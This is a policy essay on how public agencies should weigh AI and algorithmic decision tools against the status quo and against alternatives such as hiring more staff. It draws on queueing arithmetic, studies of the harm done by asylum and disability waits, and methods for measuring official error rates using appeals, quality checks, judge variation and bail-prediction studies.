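Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that an agency should ask whether a digital algorithm would work better than the officials it actually has. They see human decision-making as a kind of algorithm too, carried out by brains and committees that suffer from fatigue, prejudice and groupthink. In their view, an agency should use the digital kind only where it brings "demonstrable improvements over the status quo".

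Their companion paper, *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), sets out how an agency might check. The agency first needs enough money and expertise, a goal precise enough to express mathematically, and plenty of data that fit the people the system will serve. If these conditions hold, it compares the tool with the present process on how well each does the task and how each affects users and wider society. Even whether the data fit is partly a matter of comparison with the present process, because an unusual event such as a pandemic can make both a model trained on ordinary years and human judgment unreliable.

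Counting the harms of the status quo stops an agency from comparing software with an imaginary caseworker who is always alert and consistent. Coglianese and Lai point out that the results of US disability claims differ markedly from one official to another.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more suspicious of such comparisons. They accept that algorithms might sometimes lead to better outcomes, but argue that enthusiasts overlook what is lost when machines replace people. When people and machines decide together, attention can also drift towards the automated part and away from moral questions. A caseworker who phones Ruth may learn that she is about to lose her home, which a count of misstated dates would miss. That is a good reason to compare more than error rates, but a comparison is still needed because a caseworker with 300 open files may never call her.

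### When the service is already failing

Coglianese and Lai give the example of people who wait for hours on the phone to speak to an official. A chatbot might be much better for them, even if it is far from ideal. Hiring a few more people to answer the phones might be better still, but comparing the chatbot only with the current wait would not show this.

A failing service is hardest to defend as a baseline when the agency caused the failure. Perhaps Ruth's agency decided claims in four months until it cut a third of its caseworkers, and now takes eight. With the tool, she would wait five months, which is three fewer than today but one more than before the cuts. Using today's process as the only baseline also rewards neglect, because the longer an agency lets its queue grow, the easier it becomes to justify weak software.

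Defenders of the tool can reply that an alternative counts only if somebody will fund it. If the panel rejects the tool and the money for caseworkers never arrives, Ruth waits eight months instead of five, and a better option that nobody funded does not help her. British appraisal rules reflect this concern by making affordability one of the tests a proposed option must pass to reach the shortlist.

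It is right to exclude alternatives that nobody could pay for, but this rules out fewer options than it seems to, because the tool costs money too. If the agency will spend £2 million a year on licences, training and checking, it could consider hiring 40 caseworkers at £50,000 each instead. If the budget is reserved for technology and can't pay salaries, assessors should note this. Other reforms, such as removing a confusing question from a form, cost very little.

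A panel of officials with no control over the budget can reasonably treat it as fixed, but a minister who sets the budget cannot, because she could choose to pay for more staff. A workable test is to include an alternative in the comparison if the person who signs the approval, or anyone she answers to, could fund it, even if nobody expects them to.

### Better prediction or more staff

Research on prediction tools has begun to put figures on this choice. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studies organisations that can help only some of the people who would benefit, such as schools with too few counsellors for all the pupils at risk of dropping out. A school can pay for better predictions of which pupils would gain most, or it can hire another counsellor. Perdomo compares the two with a prediction-access ratio:

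prediction-access ratio = gain from slightly more capacity ÷ gain from slightly better prediction

In a standard linear model, the ratio equals γ/α, where α is the share of people the organisation can help. The predictor explains some share of the variation in how much people benefit from help, and γ is the square root of that share. A predictor that explains 9% of the variation has a γ of 0.3. If the school can help 5% of its pupils, the ratio is 0.3/0.05, or 6. Expanding capacity is then the better investment unless it costs more than six times as much as a comparable improvement in prediction.

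In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) tested a related model on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained software to predict how long newly registered people would stay unemployed, so that an employment office could find those likely to be out of work for more than a year, who make up about 15% of cases. The software explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical for such predictions.

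Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the worst predicted outcomes found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, the office would have had to screen about 40% of jobseekers. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then compared screening another 10% of jobseekers with improving prediction enough to explain another 10 percentage points of the variation in outcomes. With the software they had trained, extra screening usually found more of the people at risk. Better prediction found more when the office had been choosing people at random and could already screen at least a tenth of jobseekers. They conclude that improving prediction matters most when an agency has no useful predictor or when its predictor is almost perfect.

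They also tested a simple decision tree that fits on a single sheet of paper. It found between 1% and 8% fewer at-risk jobseekers than the more complex software, and an office could make up the difference by screening more people. An agency assessing a sophisticated model should therefore compare it with a paper checklist as well as with extra staff.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated better prediction by shrinking all the software's errors by the same proportion, but a real upgrade might reduce errors more for some groups than for others. Both papers concern help that does little or no harm to the people who receive it, so their findings don't carry over to fraud models or to decisions to grant or refuse claims. Offering training to somebody who would soon have found a job wastes money, but flagging an honest claimant for fraud can stop her payments.

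They also don't count against every kind of AI. The disability tool, for example, makes no predictions about claimants. If it saves caseworkers time, it adds capacity, just as hiring does. The panel should then compare what the tool and hiring would each cost per extra claim decided, and how many errors each would lead to.

### Reporting more than one baseline

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for economic analysis (EPA 2017), one baseline is enough in most cases, and several are used only when no single description of the world without the policy is reasonable. AI in a struggling agency usually requires several, because people disagree about whether the service could improve without it. An assessment should therefore report at least two baselines. A forecast of the present process shows what claimants will face if the agency rejects the tool and does nothing else.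 The best non-AI alternative with the same budget shows whether the agency could do more for claimants by other means. The assessment should also include the legal standard as a requirement, which any of the options may fail to meet.

An assessment should give the full figures for the status quo and for each alternative. The UK government advises officials against setting business as usual to zero and showing only the differences from it. Readers can better judge the success of a tool that cuts waits by three months if they see that waits are eight months today and would be five with the tool or four with more caseworkers, and that the legal limit is three.

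The assessment should also name whoever chose each baseline, and state whether they had already seen the tool's results and what they stood to gain. A supplier may prefer to start from the agency's worst month, while a staff union may favour a hiring plan that nobody has costed. Either baseline might be right, but readers need to know who chose it. If the tool does better than both baselines, the choice between them doesn't matter. If it does better than the present process but worse than hiring, the official who approves it should explain in writing why the agency isn't hiring.

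## Measuring the harm done by delay

Most agencies know how many people are waiting for a decision. To compare an AI system with the status quo, an assessor also needs to know how long those people wait and how the wait affects them. She can estimate the length of the wait with simple arithmetic. Its effects are harder to establish because people who wait a long time often differ in other ways from people who don't.

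### From a backlog to a wait

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, converts a backlog into a wait. When a queue is neither growing nor shrinking:

average wait in months = cases waiting ÷ cases decided per month

Ruth's agency takes eight months on average to decide a disability claim. If it receives and decides 1,000 claims a month, it must have 8,000 waiting. This relationship holds in whatever order the agency takes the claims. But eight months is only an average, and an agency that decides the easy claims first may leave some people waiting two years.

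A person-month of waiting is one person waiting one month. With 8,000 people in the queue, claimants wait 8,000 person-months every month, or 96,000 a year. If a tool cut the average wait to five months, the queue would hold 5,000 people and the yearly total would drop to 60,000.

The agency can't cut the backlog to 5,000 claims at once, because it first has to decide 3,000 more claims than it receives. If the tool lets caseworkers decide 1,050 claims a month, the backlog shrinks by 50 a month and takes five years to reach that level. In the first year, claimants wait about 3,600 fewer person-months, a tenth of the 36,000 the agency might promise in a business case.

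Once the backlog is down to 5,000, the agency needs to decide only 1,000 claims a month to keep the wait at five months. A temporary team that decided 3,000 extra claims and then disbanded would therefore achieve the same lasting cut in the wait as the tool. Temporary staff are a serious alternative for an agency that can keep up with new claims but has never cleared an old backlog.

Little's law becomes unreliable when a queue is changing fast. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, 115,872 people received a first decision on a British asylum claim in the year to June 2026, or about 9,700 a month. Dividing the 40,168 people waiting at the end of the year by that rate gives a wait of about four months. A year earlier, about 91,000 people were waiting, and at nearly the same pace of decisions the formula would have given more than nine months. Four months is a fair estimate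 of how long the Home Office would need to clear the present queue, but the people who received decisions that year had probably waited longer on average.

An agency that records the date of every application and decision can measure waiting times directly. It should include people still in the queue, since an average over decided cases leaves out anyone whose claim has stalled.

### Backlogs in 2026

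In British asylum cases, the queue for a first decision has shrunk while the queue for appeals has grown. According to the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?* (2026), 40,168 people were awaiting a first decision in June 2026, 56% fewer than a year earlier and 77% fewer than at the June 2023 peak of 175,457. The tribunal that hears appeals had 6,319 open asylum cases in June 2022. In June 2026 it had a record 90,341, as Jones (2026) reported in *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*.

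Other British tribunals are also falling behind. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) counted 887,000 open cases at the end of June 2026, up 16% in a year and the most since 2013. Open appeals about benefits and child support rose by 63%. Between April and June, the tribunal that hears these appeals received 55% more of them than in the same months of 2025 but closed only 9% more. Open employment claims by individuals rose by 51%, and the employment tribunals closed 6% fewer of them.

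Waits for American disability claimants had already grown before 2026. In the late 2010s the Social Security Administration typically took 110 to 120 days to make a first decision, according to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. In the first eight months of the 2024 fiscal year it took 230 days on average.

### Waiting for asylum

An applicant whose asylum claim takes three years may have lost her papers, fallen ill or fled a country where conditions keep changing. If she is later out of work, any of these could be the reason. To isolate the effect of waiting, researchers look for people who waited longer by chance.

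Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence (2016), in *When lives are put on hold*, found such people in Switzerland. Swiss officials tended to let similar claims from one country build up and decide them in a batch. Someone who applied just before officials dealt with a batch got a quick answer, while a compatriot who applied just afterwards had to wait for the next batch. According to the Economics Observatory, the study covered 17,360 people who applied between 1994 and 2004. Its most demanding comparison matched people from the same country who had applied in the same week.

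An extra year of waiting lowered the refugees' later employment rate by 4 to 5 percentage points. Because few of them had jobs to begin with, this was a relative drop of 16% to 23%. The effect was about the same for men and women and across ages and countries of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think this pattern fits discouragement better than a loss of skills. In *Shorter asylum procedures reduce unemployment* (2016), they roughly estimate that cutting the average Swiss wait by 66 days, or 10%, would save the public more than 5 million francs through lower spending on social benefits and higher tax revenue.

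In *An estimate of the effect of waiting time*, Hvidtfeldt, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2018) applied the Swiss method to 14,528 refugees in Denmark, where officials also decide claims in batches. They wanted to separate the effect of waiting itself from the effect of starting later. Denmark barred asylum seekers from working for almost the whole period of the study, so those who waited longer had less time to find a job. Suppose two refugees apply on the same day, and one gets her residence permit after a year and the other after two. Five years after applying, the first has had four years to find a job and the second has had three, so the second is less likely to be employed even if the wait did her no damage.

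Their model is:

employment rate = θ × years waiting + δ × years since the permit

Here δ is the rise in employment for each year after the permit, and θ is the effect of the waiting itself, which could be good or bad. Years since the permit are years since the application minus years waiting, so the same model can also be written:

employment rate = (θ − δ) × years waiting + δ × years since the application

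The researchers estimated θ at 0.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and θ − δ at −3.2. Employment therefore rose by about 3.6 points for each year after the permit. Refugees who waited an extra year had one fewer of those years, and this late start accounts for almost the entire loss. The researchers do not call their estimates causal, because officials may have taken longer over some people for reasons missing from the records.

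The Swedish evidence is similar. In 2014 a surge in asylum applications more than doubled Sweden's processing time from about 180 days within a few months, so people who applied slightly later waited much longer. *Limbo or Leverage?* (Åslund, Engdahl and Rosenqvist, 2022) found that each extra month of waiting cut refugees' total earnings over the four years after they applied by 2.3%. Over seven years the loss was about €755 per month of waiting. However, people who had waited longer did better when measured from the date of the decision, apparently because they had used the time to prepare. Sweden let asylum seekers work and choose where to live, although official records listed only 494 as employed in 2015.

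An agency can use these results to estimate roughly how a shorter wait would affect employment. If 10,000 people who will eventually receive asylum each wait six months less, the Danish estimate implies that about 160 more of them would be in work at a given time after they apply, and the Swiss estimate implies 200 to 250. All three studies followed people who were allowed to stay, so they provide no evidence about how waiting affects people whom the government later refuses.

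The evidence on mental health is less settled. *Length of stay in asylum centres and mental health in asylum seekers* found that psychiatric referrals in Denmark rose with time spent in the centres, but illness can itself lengthen a case. Hvidtfeldt, Petersen and Norredam (2020), in *Prolonged periods of waiting for an asylum decision*, tried to remove that problem. They followed about 46,000 refugees who had settled in Denmark since 1995 and left out anyone with a humanitarian permit, because Denmark gave those permits to seriously ill people and took longer to process their cases.

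They then counted first contacts with a psychiatric hospital after each refugee received a permit. Compared with people who had waited six months or less, the risk was 22% higher for those who had waited 13 to 24 months and 46% higher for those who had waited longer than two years. The absolute difference is smaller than these percentages suggest. During the first three years, about 26 per 1,000 refugees with short waits received a diagnosis per year, compared with about 32 per 1,000 of those with the longest waits. These figures miss anyone who became ill and recovered before the decision, and anyone who never went to hospital.

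Åslund and his co-authors found no such harm in Sweden, in prescriptions or hospital stays. Their study is more likely to have isolated cause and effect, because the delay affected everyone who applied at the wrong time. But the two results could both be right. The Swedish waits grew from about six months to about a year, while the Danish risk rose mainly among people who waited longer than a year. Denmark also kept most of them in remote centres without work.

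Refugees can face another wait after they are granted asylum, since many travel alone and apply to bring their families once they have a permit. Hvidtfeldt, Petersen and Norredam (2021), in *Waiting for family reunification and the risk of mental disorders*, followed 6,176 fathers in this position. While they were still separated from their wives and children, their risk of a psychiatric diagnosis was about twice as high as after the family arrived. An assessment that counts delay only up to the asylum decision would miss this second wait.

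### Waiting for disability benefits

How long an applicant for American disability insurance waits depends largely on chance, because each office assigns claims to examiners more or less at random and some examiners are quicker than others. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015) studied claims decided in 2005. The average examiner took around three months, and the slow ones took about two months longer than the fast ones. Slow examiners were no more or less likely to approve a claim, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the decision.

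Applicants have a strong reason not to work while they wait, since earning more than a set amount makes them ineligible. Once approved, they can work for a trial period without losing the benefit. Among people approved at the first attempt, each extra month of processing reduced the share in work in later years by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, or 4% to 5%, and lowered annual earnings by $130 to $240. The effect on employment lasted at least six years.

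By 2024 the average first decision took almost four months longer than in the late 2010s. If each extra month reduced later employment as much as it did in the study, the share of newly approved claimants who later work would be 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. This is an extrapolation, because the examiners' decision times in the study differed by only about two months.

Autor and colleagues also found that delays had a detectable effect on later work only when they lasted beyond five months after the disability started, which is the earliest that payments can begin. The psychiatric risk in Denmark likewise grew mainly after the first year. An assessor who adds up person-months treats 8,000 people waiting one extra month and 400 people waiting an extra 20 months as equal, though the second group probably suffers more. She should therefore report how many people wait longer than five, 12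 and 24 months alongside the total.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

*Social Security Disability* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, covers about 9 million appeals that Americans filed against disability decisions between the 2008 and 2019 fiscal years. Of the applicants who appealed, 109,725 died before they received a final decision. From 2014 to 2019, about 48,000 people went bankrupt while their appeals were pending. For people who applied in 2015 and appealed, the median time from claim to final decision was 839 days.

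The wait may not have caused all of these deaths. People who apply for disability benefits are often very ill, and the auditors did not test whether waiting had caused any death or bankruptcy. They cite the agency's actuaries, who found that people waiting for a hearing died at about 2.5 times the rate of the general population, after adjusting for age and sex. But recently approved applicants died about four times as often as those still waiting, mainly because the agency approves the sickest applicants first. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the wait. To do that, researchers would have to compare death rates among similar people whose cases went to fast and slow officials, as Autor's team did for employment.

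The same caution applies to bankruptcy. About 45,000 applicants had gone bankrupt before they claimed, and another 90,000 went bankrupt after a final decision. Some of the people who went bankrupt while waiting for a final decision would have done so however quickly the agency worked.

Even if the wait killed nobody, it harmed some of the people who died waiting. About half of all completed appeals succeeded, so tens of thousands of these applicants may have died without money they were entitled to. Their families could sometimes claim the arrears, but the applicants had lived without the income. The assessor can measure this harm without knowing what caused the deaths. She needs the number of people who died in the queue, the share who would have won, and how many would have received a decision in time under the alternative.

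### Delay in the courts

More than a fifth of the people in American prisons and jails are awaiting trial. Some bail judges detain people more readily than others, and courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so economists have been able to compare defendants who were detained with similar defendants who were released. Detention made a conviction more likely, mostly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It also reduced defendants' later employment in regular jobs and their use of work-related benefits, and had no net effect on future crime.

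These results are only indirect evidence about the harm of delay, because they compare being held with being free and don't show how much harm a seventh month in jail adds. Many defendants plead guilty to get out, and some of the damage may happen in the first few days, when a person loses a job or a home. An assessor can count extra months in custody as a harm in themselves, but she can't assume that each month has the same effect on convictions.

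Victims and witnesses can also withdraw while they wait for a trial. If a key witness withdraws, the prosecution may collapse and a defendant who would have been convicted may go free. Some people would have withdrawn even without a long wait, so counting every withdrawal overstates the harm of delay. A court can estimate that harm more accurately by comparing how often people withdrew in similar cases that received early and late trial dates for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as courtroom availability.

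### People who gain from delay

Some people waiting for a decision prefer delay. An asylum applicant who expects a refusal can usually remain in the country until her appeal is over. A defendant on bail who expects a prison sentence has little reason to want an early trial, and an employer who expects to lose a claim keeps the money in the meantime. Agencies can gain too. The US disability programme pays successful applicants up to 17 months of arrears without interest, so the government has had free use of their money.

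An agency that counts every person-month of waiting as an equal harm treats a wait that someone welcomes the same as a wait for overdue help. The assessor can instead split the queue by expected outcome. EIN put the British asylum grant rate at 38% in the year to June 2026, which suggests that about 15,000 of the 40,168 people waiting would be allowed to stay at the first decision. Others will win on appeal. The split is uncertain because the grant rate was 48% a year earlier and 77% in 2022. People who are likely to be refused may also find the wait hard, since they may believe their claims are strong and live with the same uncertainty as everyone else.

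Faster decisions may also change who applies. Fewer people may make weak claims if doing so no longer lets them stay in the country for two years, and more people may make good claims if these succeed within a month. Åslund and colleagues mention this possible effect on arrivals, which a forecast misses if it assumes a fixed number of applications. They also mention that faster decisions may require more money or reduce legal certainty.

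### Why minutes saved may not shorten the wait

A claim that takes eight months to decide may need only ten hours of staff time. The rest of the time, it waits in a queue, or the agency waits for a doctor, an interpreter or another department. Suppose a supplier reports, without independent confirmation, that its tool cuts drafting from two hours to one. Even if that figure is right, the caseworker still spends nine hours on the claim, so the agency can decide at most about 11% more claims with the same staff.

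It will achieve even that only if the claims are waiting on caseworkers' time. In Denmark, officials told Hvidtfeldt and colleagues that a shortage of translators had delayed interviews, and that the immigration service had put whole countries' applications on hold after events such as the capture of Saddam Hussein. In Britain, the Illegal Migration Act stopped officials from deciding many claims made on or after 7 March 2023, and quicker drafting could not have changed that. The government lifted the block in July 2024, and the queue shrank every quarter once decisions had fully resumed at the end of that year.

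The bottleneck is the stage that limits how many cases get through. Imagine an asylum agency that receives 900 claims a month and has enough interviewers for 800. Its caseworkers could decide 1,000 claims a month, but only 800 interviewed applicants reach them. They refuse half, and three-quarters of those refused appeal. That makes 300 appeals a month, exactly as many as the tribunal can hear.

| Cases per month | Today | AI speeds up decisions | Agency also moves caseworkers to interviews |
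|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Interviews held | 800 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Decisions staff could make | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| Decisions made | 800 | 800 | 1,000 |
| New appeals | 300 | 300 | 375 |
| Appeals heard | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Change in queue for a first decision | +100 | +100 | −100 |
| Change in queue for an appeal | 0 | 0 | +75 |

Speeding up decisions doesn't shorten the first queue, because interviews were the bottleneck. It only gives the caseworkers more spare time. When the agency moves some of them to interviewing, the queue starts to shrink, but for every 100 people who leave it, 75 join the queue at the tribunal. Suppose 3,000 people were waiting there at the start, and the average wait for an appeal was ten months. After a year, the tribunal queue holds 3,900 people and would take 13 months to clear.

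The agency has still done some good. The two queues together used to grow by 100 people a month and now shrink by 25, and more applicants with good claims get permission to stay. But a press release that covered only the first queue would make the improvement in the size of the backlog look four times as large as it is.

The British figures resemble the last column. The number of people awaiting a first decision fell by 56% in the year to June 2026, but the number receiving government housing or financial support fell by only 12%, to 93,293. The Home Office concludes that most of the people receiving support are elsewhere in the system, for instance waiting for an appeal. A lower grant rate probably contributed, since officials now refuse about six in ten people at the first decision and many of them can appeal.

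A small time saving at the bottleneck can matter a great deal. If an agency receives 1,000 claims a month and decides 980, its queue grows every month, but deciding 3% more claims would make it shrink. An assessor can therefore learn little from the size of a time saving without knowing where in the process it falls and how close the agency is to keeping up.

### Whether AI has shortened a real queue

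British asylum caseworkers were using two AI tools by April 2026, and their queue has fallen fast, but this doesn't show that the tools shortened it. The Home Office attributes the rise in decisions since 2023 to several factors, including more decision-makers and higher productivity. Its explanation doesn't mention AI or break down the rise by factor.

The queue shrank because officials made about as many decisions in the year to June 2026 as in the year before, while new claims fell by 21%. This gives little support to the idea that the tools cut the queue. The tools may still have helped, for example by allowing fewer caseworkers to do the same work or by making up for harder cases. The published totals can't settle this, and neither can the Home Office's own trials, which measured the time caseworkers saved on individual tasks.

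Similarly, the department's assessment of the Canadian employment insurance model doesn't include waiting times, so readers can't check whether claimants later got their money sooner.

To show that a tool had shortened the queue, an agency would have to publish the number of cases received and closed at every stage, the waiting times and the number of staff, before and after it introduced the tool. The staff figures matter because managers may treat saved time as a reason to cut jobs. If each caseworker decides 10% more claims but the agency lets a tenth of its caseworkers go, it decides 1% fewer claims overall, so Ruth waits slightly longer and the only benefit is a saving in the agency's budget.

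## Measuring how often people decide wrongly

An assessor can count months of waiting from an agency's records, but not wrong decisions, because few administrative decisions can be checked against a known correct answer. If a caseworker writes down the wrong date of diagnosis, anyone can check it against the file, but no document settles whether a claimant is too disabled to work. In an asylum case, an official has to judge whether the applicant would face persecution at home, and if he lets her stay, nobody finds out whether he was right.

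Agencies and researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. They look at appeals, have a quality team mark decisions, compare officials who handle similar cases, or ask a second official to decide the same case. The resulting figures are easy to mistake for error rates.

### Appeals

British judges decided 14,117 asylum appeals in 2025 and allowed 39.5% of them, or about 5,600, according to the *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom* from ECRE, a European network of refugee organisations. AIDA's *Overview of statistical practice* lists 80,264 refusals at the first decision in the same year. The successful appeals equal 7% of those refusals, so the 39.5% success rate does not show that officials get four refusals in ten wrong.

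Neither percentage is the share of refusals that were wrong. According to AIDA, the refusals and the appeals in any one year concern different applicants. To calculate a proper reversal rate, the Home Office would have to follow everyone it refused in a given month until their last appeal ended. It can't easily do so because its systems and the tribunals' share no unique identifier for each person, according to the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025).

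Even complete appeal records would leave out anyone who was wrongly refused and never appealed, and they would contain almost no evidence of applications that were wrongly granted. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which makes officials look less accurate than they are. But most asylum appellants in 2025 could not find a legal aid lawyer, so some probably lost cases they should have won.

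Withdrawn appeals complicate the figure further. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a blog post on Home Office decisions, notes that 37% of asylum appeals ended in withdrawal and that the government does not publish the reasons. ECRE found that in the vast majority of withdrawals in 2025, the Home Office withdrew its refusal, either to grant permission to stay or to decide again. Suppose 37 of 100 appeals end in withdrawal and judges decide the other 63, allowing about 25. If the Home Office dropped its refusal in 30 of the withdrawn cases, up to 55 of the 100 refusals were overturned or withdrawn, though it may later refuse some of those people again.

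A successful appeal doesn't prove that the official was wrong. The National Audit Office points out that waiting can itself make an appeal more likely to succeed. By the hearing, an applicant may have a new medical report, or a war may have started in her country. An assessor can learn more from appeals by reading a sample of judgments and separating cases in which the official misjudged the evidence available at the time from those decided on new evidence or circumstances.

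### Internal quality checks

Quality teams can mark grants as well as refusals, without waiting for an appeal. In British asylum casework, they rate the impact of any casework or process errors against agreed marking standards, as Norris (2026) told Parliament. The results vary greatly with the threshold for counting an error. AIDA's *Regular procedure* reports that 52% of decisions in 2024 met the Home Office's standards. It also cites the National Audit Office's finding that 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors". *A quick one from me on the stats* gives an internal fail rate of 6%.

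These figures may cover different periods, but much of the gap probably comes from where the markers set the threshold for an error. An assessor could put the status quo's error rate at 6% or 48%, depending on which figure she used. In February 2026 Norris said the Home Office had delayed its 2024/25 quality figures while it reviewed the methodology and thresholds.

A bad mark is also different from a wrong decision. An official may conduct a poor interview and still grant asylum to someone who needs it, or write a tidy letter that refuses a refugee. An assessor who counts every bad mark as a wrong decision will overstate the harm of the present process and still miss wrong decisions that were written up well.

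Some decisions are never checked. *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined the Home Office's work during an earlier drive to clear the asylum backlog. It found that 22% of all decisions since June 2022 were withdrawals, meaning claims the Home Office closed without granting or refusing them. Only one of these withdrawals had undergone formal quality assurance.

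Measured error rates also depend on the period studied. The Home Office aims for at least 75% of asylum decisions and interviews to earn one of the top two quality scores, and ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) reports that its main decision-making units had missed this target for over two years. The inspectors blamed a focus on productivity, rushed recruitment and shortened training, among other causes. Figures from such a period may understate how accurate the same officials would be in a year with less pressure.

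### Comparing officials with one another

If a clerk assigns cases at random, every official in an office should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims. Large differences in how often they grant claims must then come from the officials. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this reasoning to American asylum cases. It analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers on applicants from eleven countries, and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. It also examined 126,000 decisions by the Board of Immigration Appeals and 4,215 by the federal appeals courts.

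In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68%, depending on the officer. Colombians in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a separate analysis of American immigration judges, estimated that the judge assigned could change a typical applicant's chances by more than 56 percentage points.

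If each case has one right answer, these gaps set a minimum for the number of errors. Suppose two judges who grant 5% and 88% of similar cases both decided the same 100 cases. They would disagree about at least 83, and one of them would be wrong each time, so at least 83 of their 200 decisions would be wrong. The figures can't show which judge made more of the mistakes. Sometimes the law leaves room for two reasonable answers, and then the disagreement is unfair to applicants even if neither judge has made an error.

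Equal grant rates don't show that officials are deciding cases correctly. Two officials who each grant half their cases could disagree about every one of them, and an office where everyone follows the same bad guidance will look consistent. An agency could remove the gap in grant rates by ordering everyone to grant 40% of cases, without making any decision more accurate. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals, among other reforms, but not enforced quotas.

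Benefit agencies have similar problems. Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an administrative law context* compares the asylum findings with disability adjudication, where attempts at reform have gone badly. Autor's study of delay showed that American disability examiners also receive claims more or less at random, so researchers can estimate how many results depend on the examiner.

Suppose the strictest examiners at Ruth's agency grant 35% of claims and the most lenient grant 55%. If the lenient examiners would grant every claim that the strict ones would, 35% of claimants always win, 45% always lose, and the result for the other 20% depends on the examiner. The share that depends on the examiner is higher if the examiners also disagree about which claims are strongest.

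An official can also be inconsistent from one case to the next. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue studied whether asylum judges' decisions depended on the previous case. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) summarises their work as showing that a judge's grants and refusals alternate more often than they should, which suggests that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy. A judge who has just granted a claim may expect the next one to be weak, as a gambler expects black after a run of red. This is stronger evidence of error than a difference between two judges' decisions, because no reading of the law makes the previous applicant's case relevant.

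### A blind second decision

An agency can also have a second official decide the same file and compare the results. The second official should not know the first decision. In experiments with invented cases, judges have shown anchoring, where an initial figure pulls their own judgment towards it, and confirmation bias, where they favour evidence for what they already believe. A reviewer who reads the refusal letter first is open to both biases.

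Suppose two officials decide the same files blind and disagree about 20%. If each file has one right answer, their average error rate is at least 10%, because one of them is wrong in every disputed file. If they make mistakes equally often and independently, each has an error rate e for which:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

With 20% disagreement, the estimated error rate e is about 11%. The true rate could be much higher, because officials with the same training and guidance will often make the same mistake, and a file that both get wrong counts as agreement.

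The second official also reads a record of the interview instead of meeting the applicant, and she knows that nobody's benefit or safety depends on her answer. These differences in the task will cause some of the disagreement.

### The bail study

Bail seems to offer a way to measure wrong decisions without a record of the right ones. A judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial, and if she releases him, the court later learns whether he came back and whether the police arrested him again. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used such records to compare American judges with a machine-learning model that predicted what each defendant would do. The law required the judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so they had much the same task as the model.

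In the researchers' simulation, following the model's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" is a loose term here, because the main measure was failure to appear in court.

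The study also found a pattern in the judges' mistakes. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and too harsh with low-risk people who faced a serious one. Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges at reducing crime. Such a model copies a judge's general habits but leaves out her day-to-day variation.

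The gain might partly reflect different priorities. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, explain how officials can look less accurate than software only because they disagree with each other about how cautious to be. For example, two judges might read risk equally well, but the lenient one jails 50% of the defendants who would offend and 10% of those who wouldn't, while the strict one jails 90% and 50%. On average, they jail 70% of those who would offend and 30% of the others. A model that reads risk no better but applies one consistent threshold might jail 80% of those who would offend and the same 30% of the others.

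This explanation is incomplete, though, because Kleinberg and colleagues found that the additional defendants stricter judges jail come from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than being just the next-riskiest.

Other evidence is less favourable to algorithms. Rambachan reanalysed the same records with fewer assumptions about what judges value and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using a model to replace those judges' mistaken decisions improved results, but using it to replace every decision had an ambiguous effect that depended on how policymakers valued the different outcomes.

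In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used data from a live trial in Wisconsin to evaluate a simpler risk score based on nine factors about a defendant's age and record. They estimated that following the score alone would lead to worse decisions than the judge made, in particular by imposing cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The bail simulation shows that judges' decisions could be improved, but an agency can't assume that the product it is buying would improve them.

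### Outcomes that nobody observes

The bail records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because officials' decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting this problem while advising a small lender. If an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have rejected, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower had repaid, but if the officer had rejected a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record. When software and officials disagree, an analyst can therefore check the outcome only if the software is the stricter of the two.

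If the judge knew something that the file leaves out, we can't assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released ones with similar files. Suppose a judge jails a defendant for threatening a witness in the courtroom. Released defendants with the same age and record made no such threat, so their behaviour makes him look safer than he is.

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, offer a remedy for cases where the agency has recorded the missing fact but the model can't use it. They first predict outcomes using everything in the records, then train the final model to reproduce those predictions from the permitted facts alone. The remedy isn't available if nobody recorded the missing fact.

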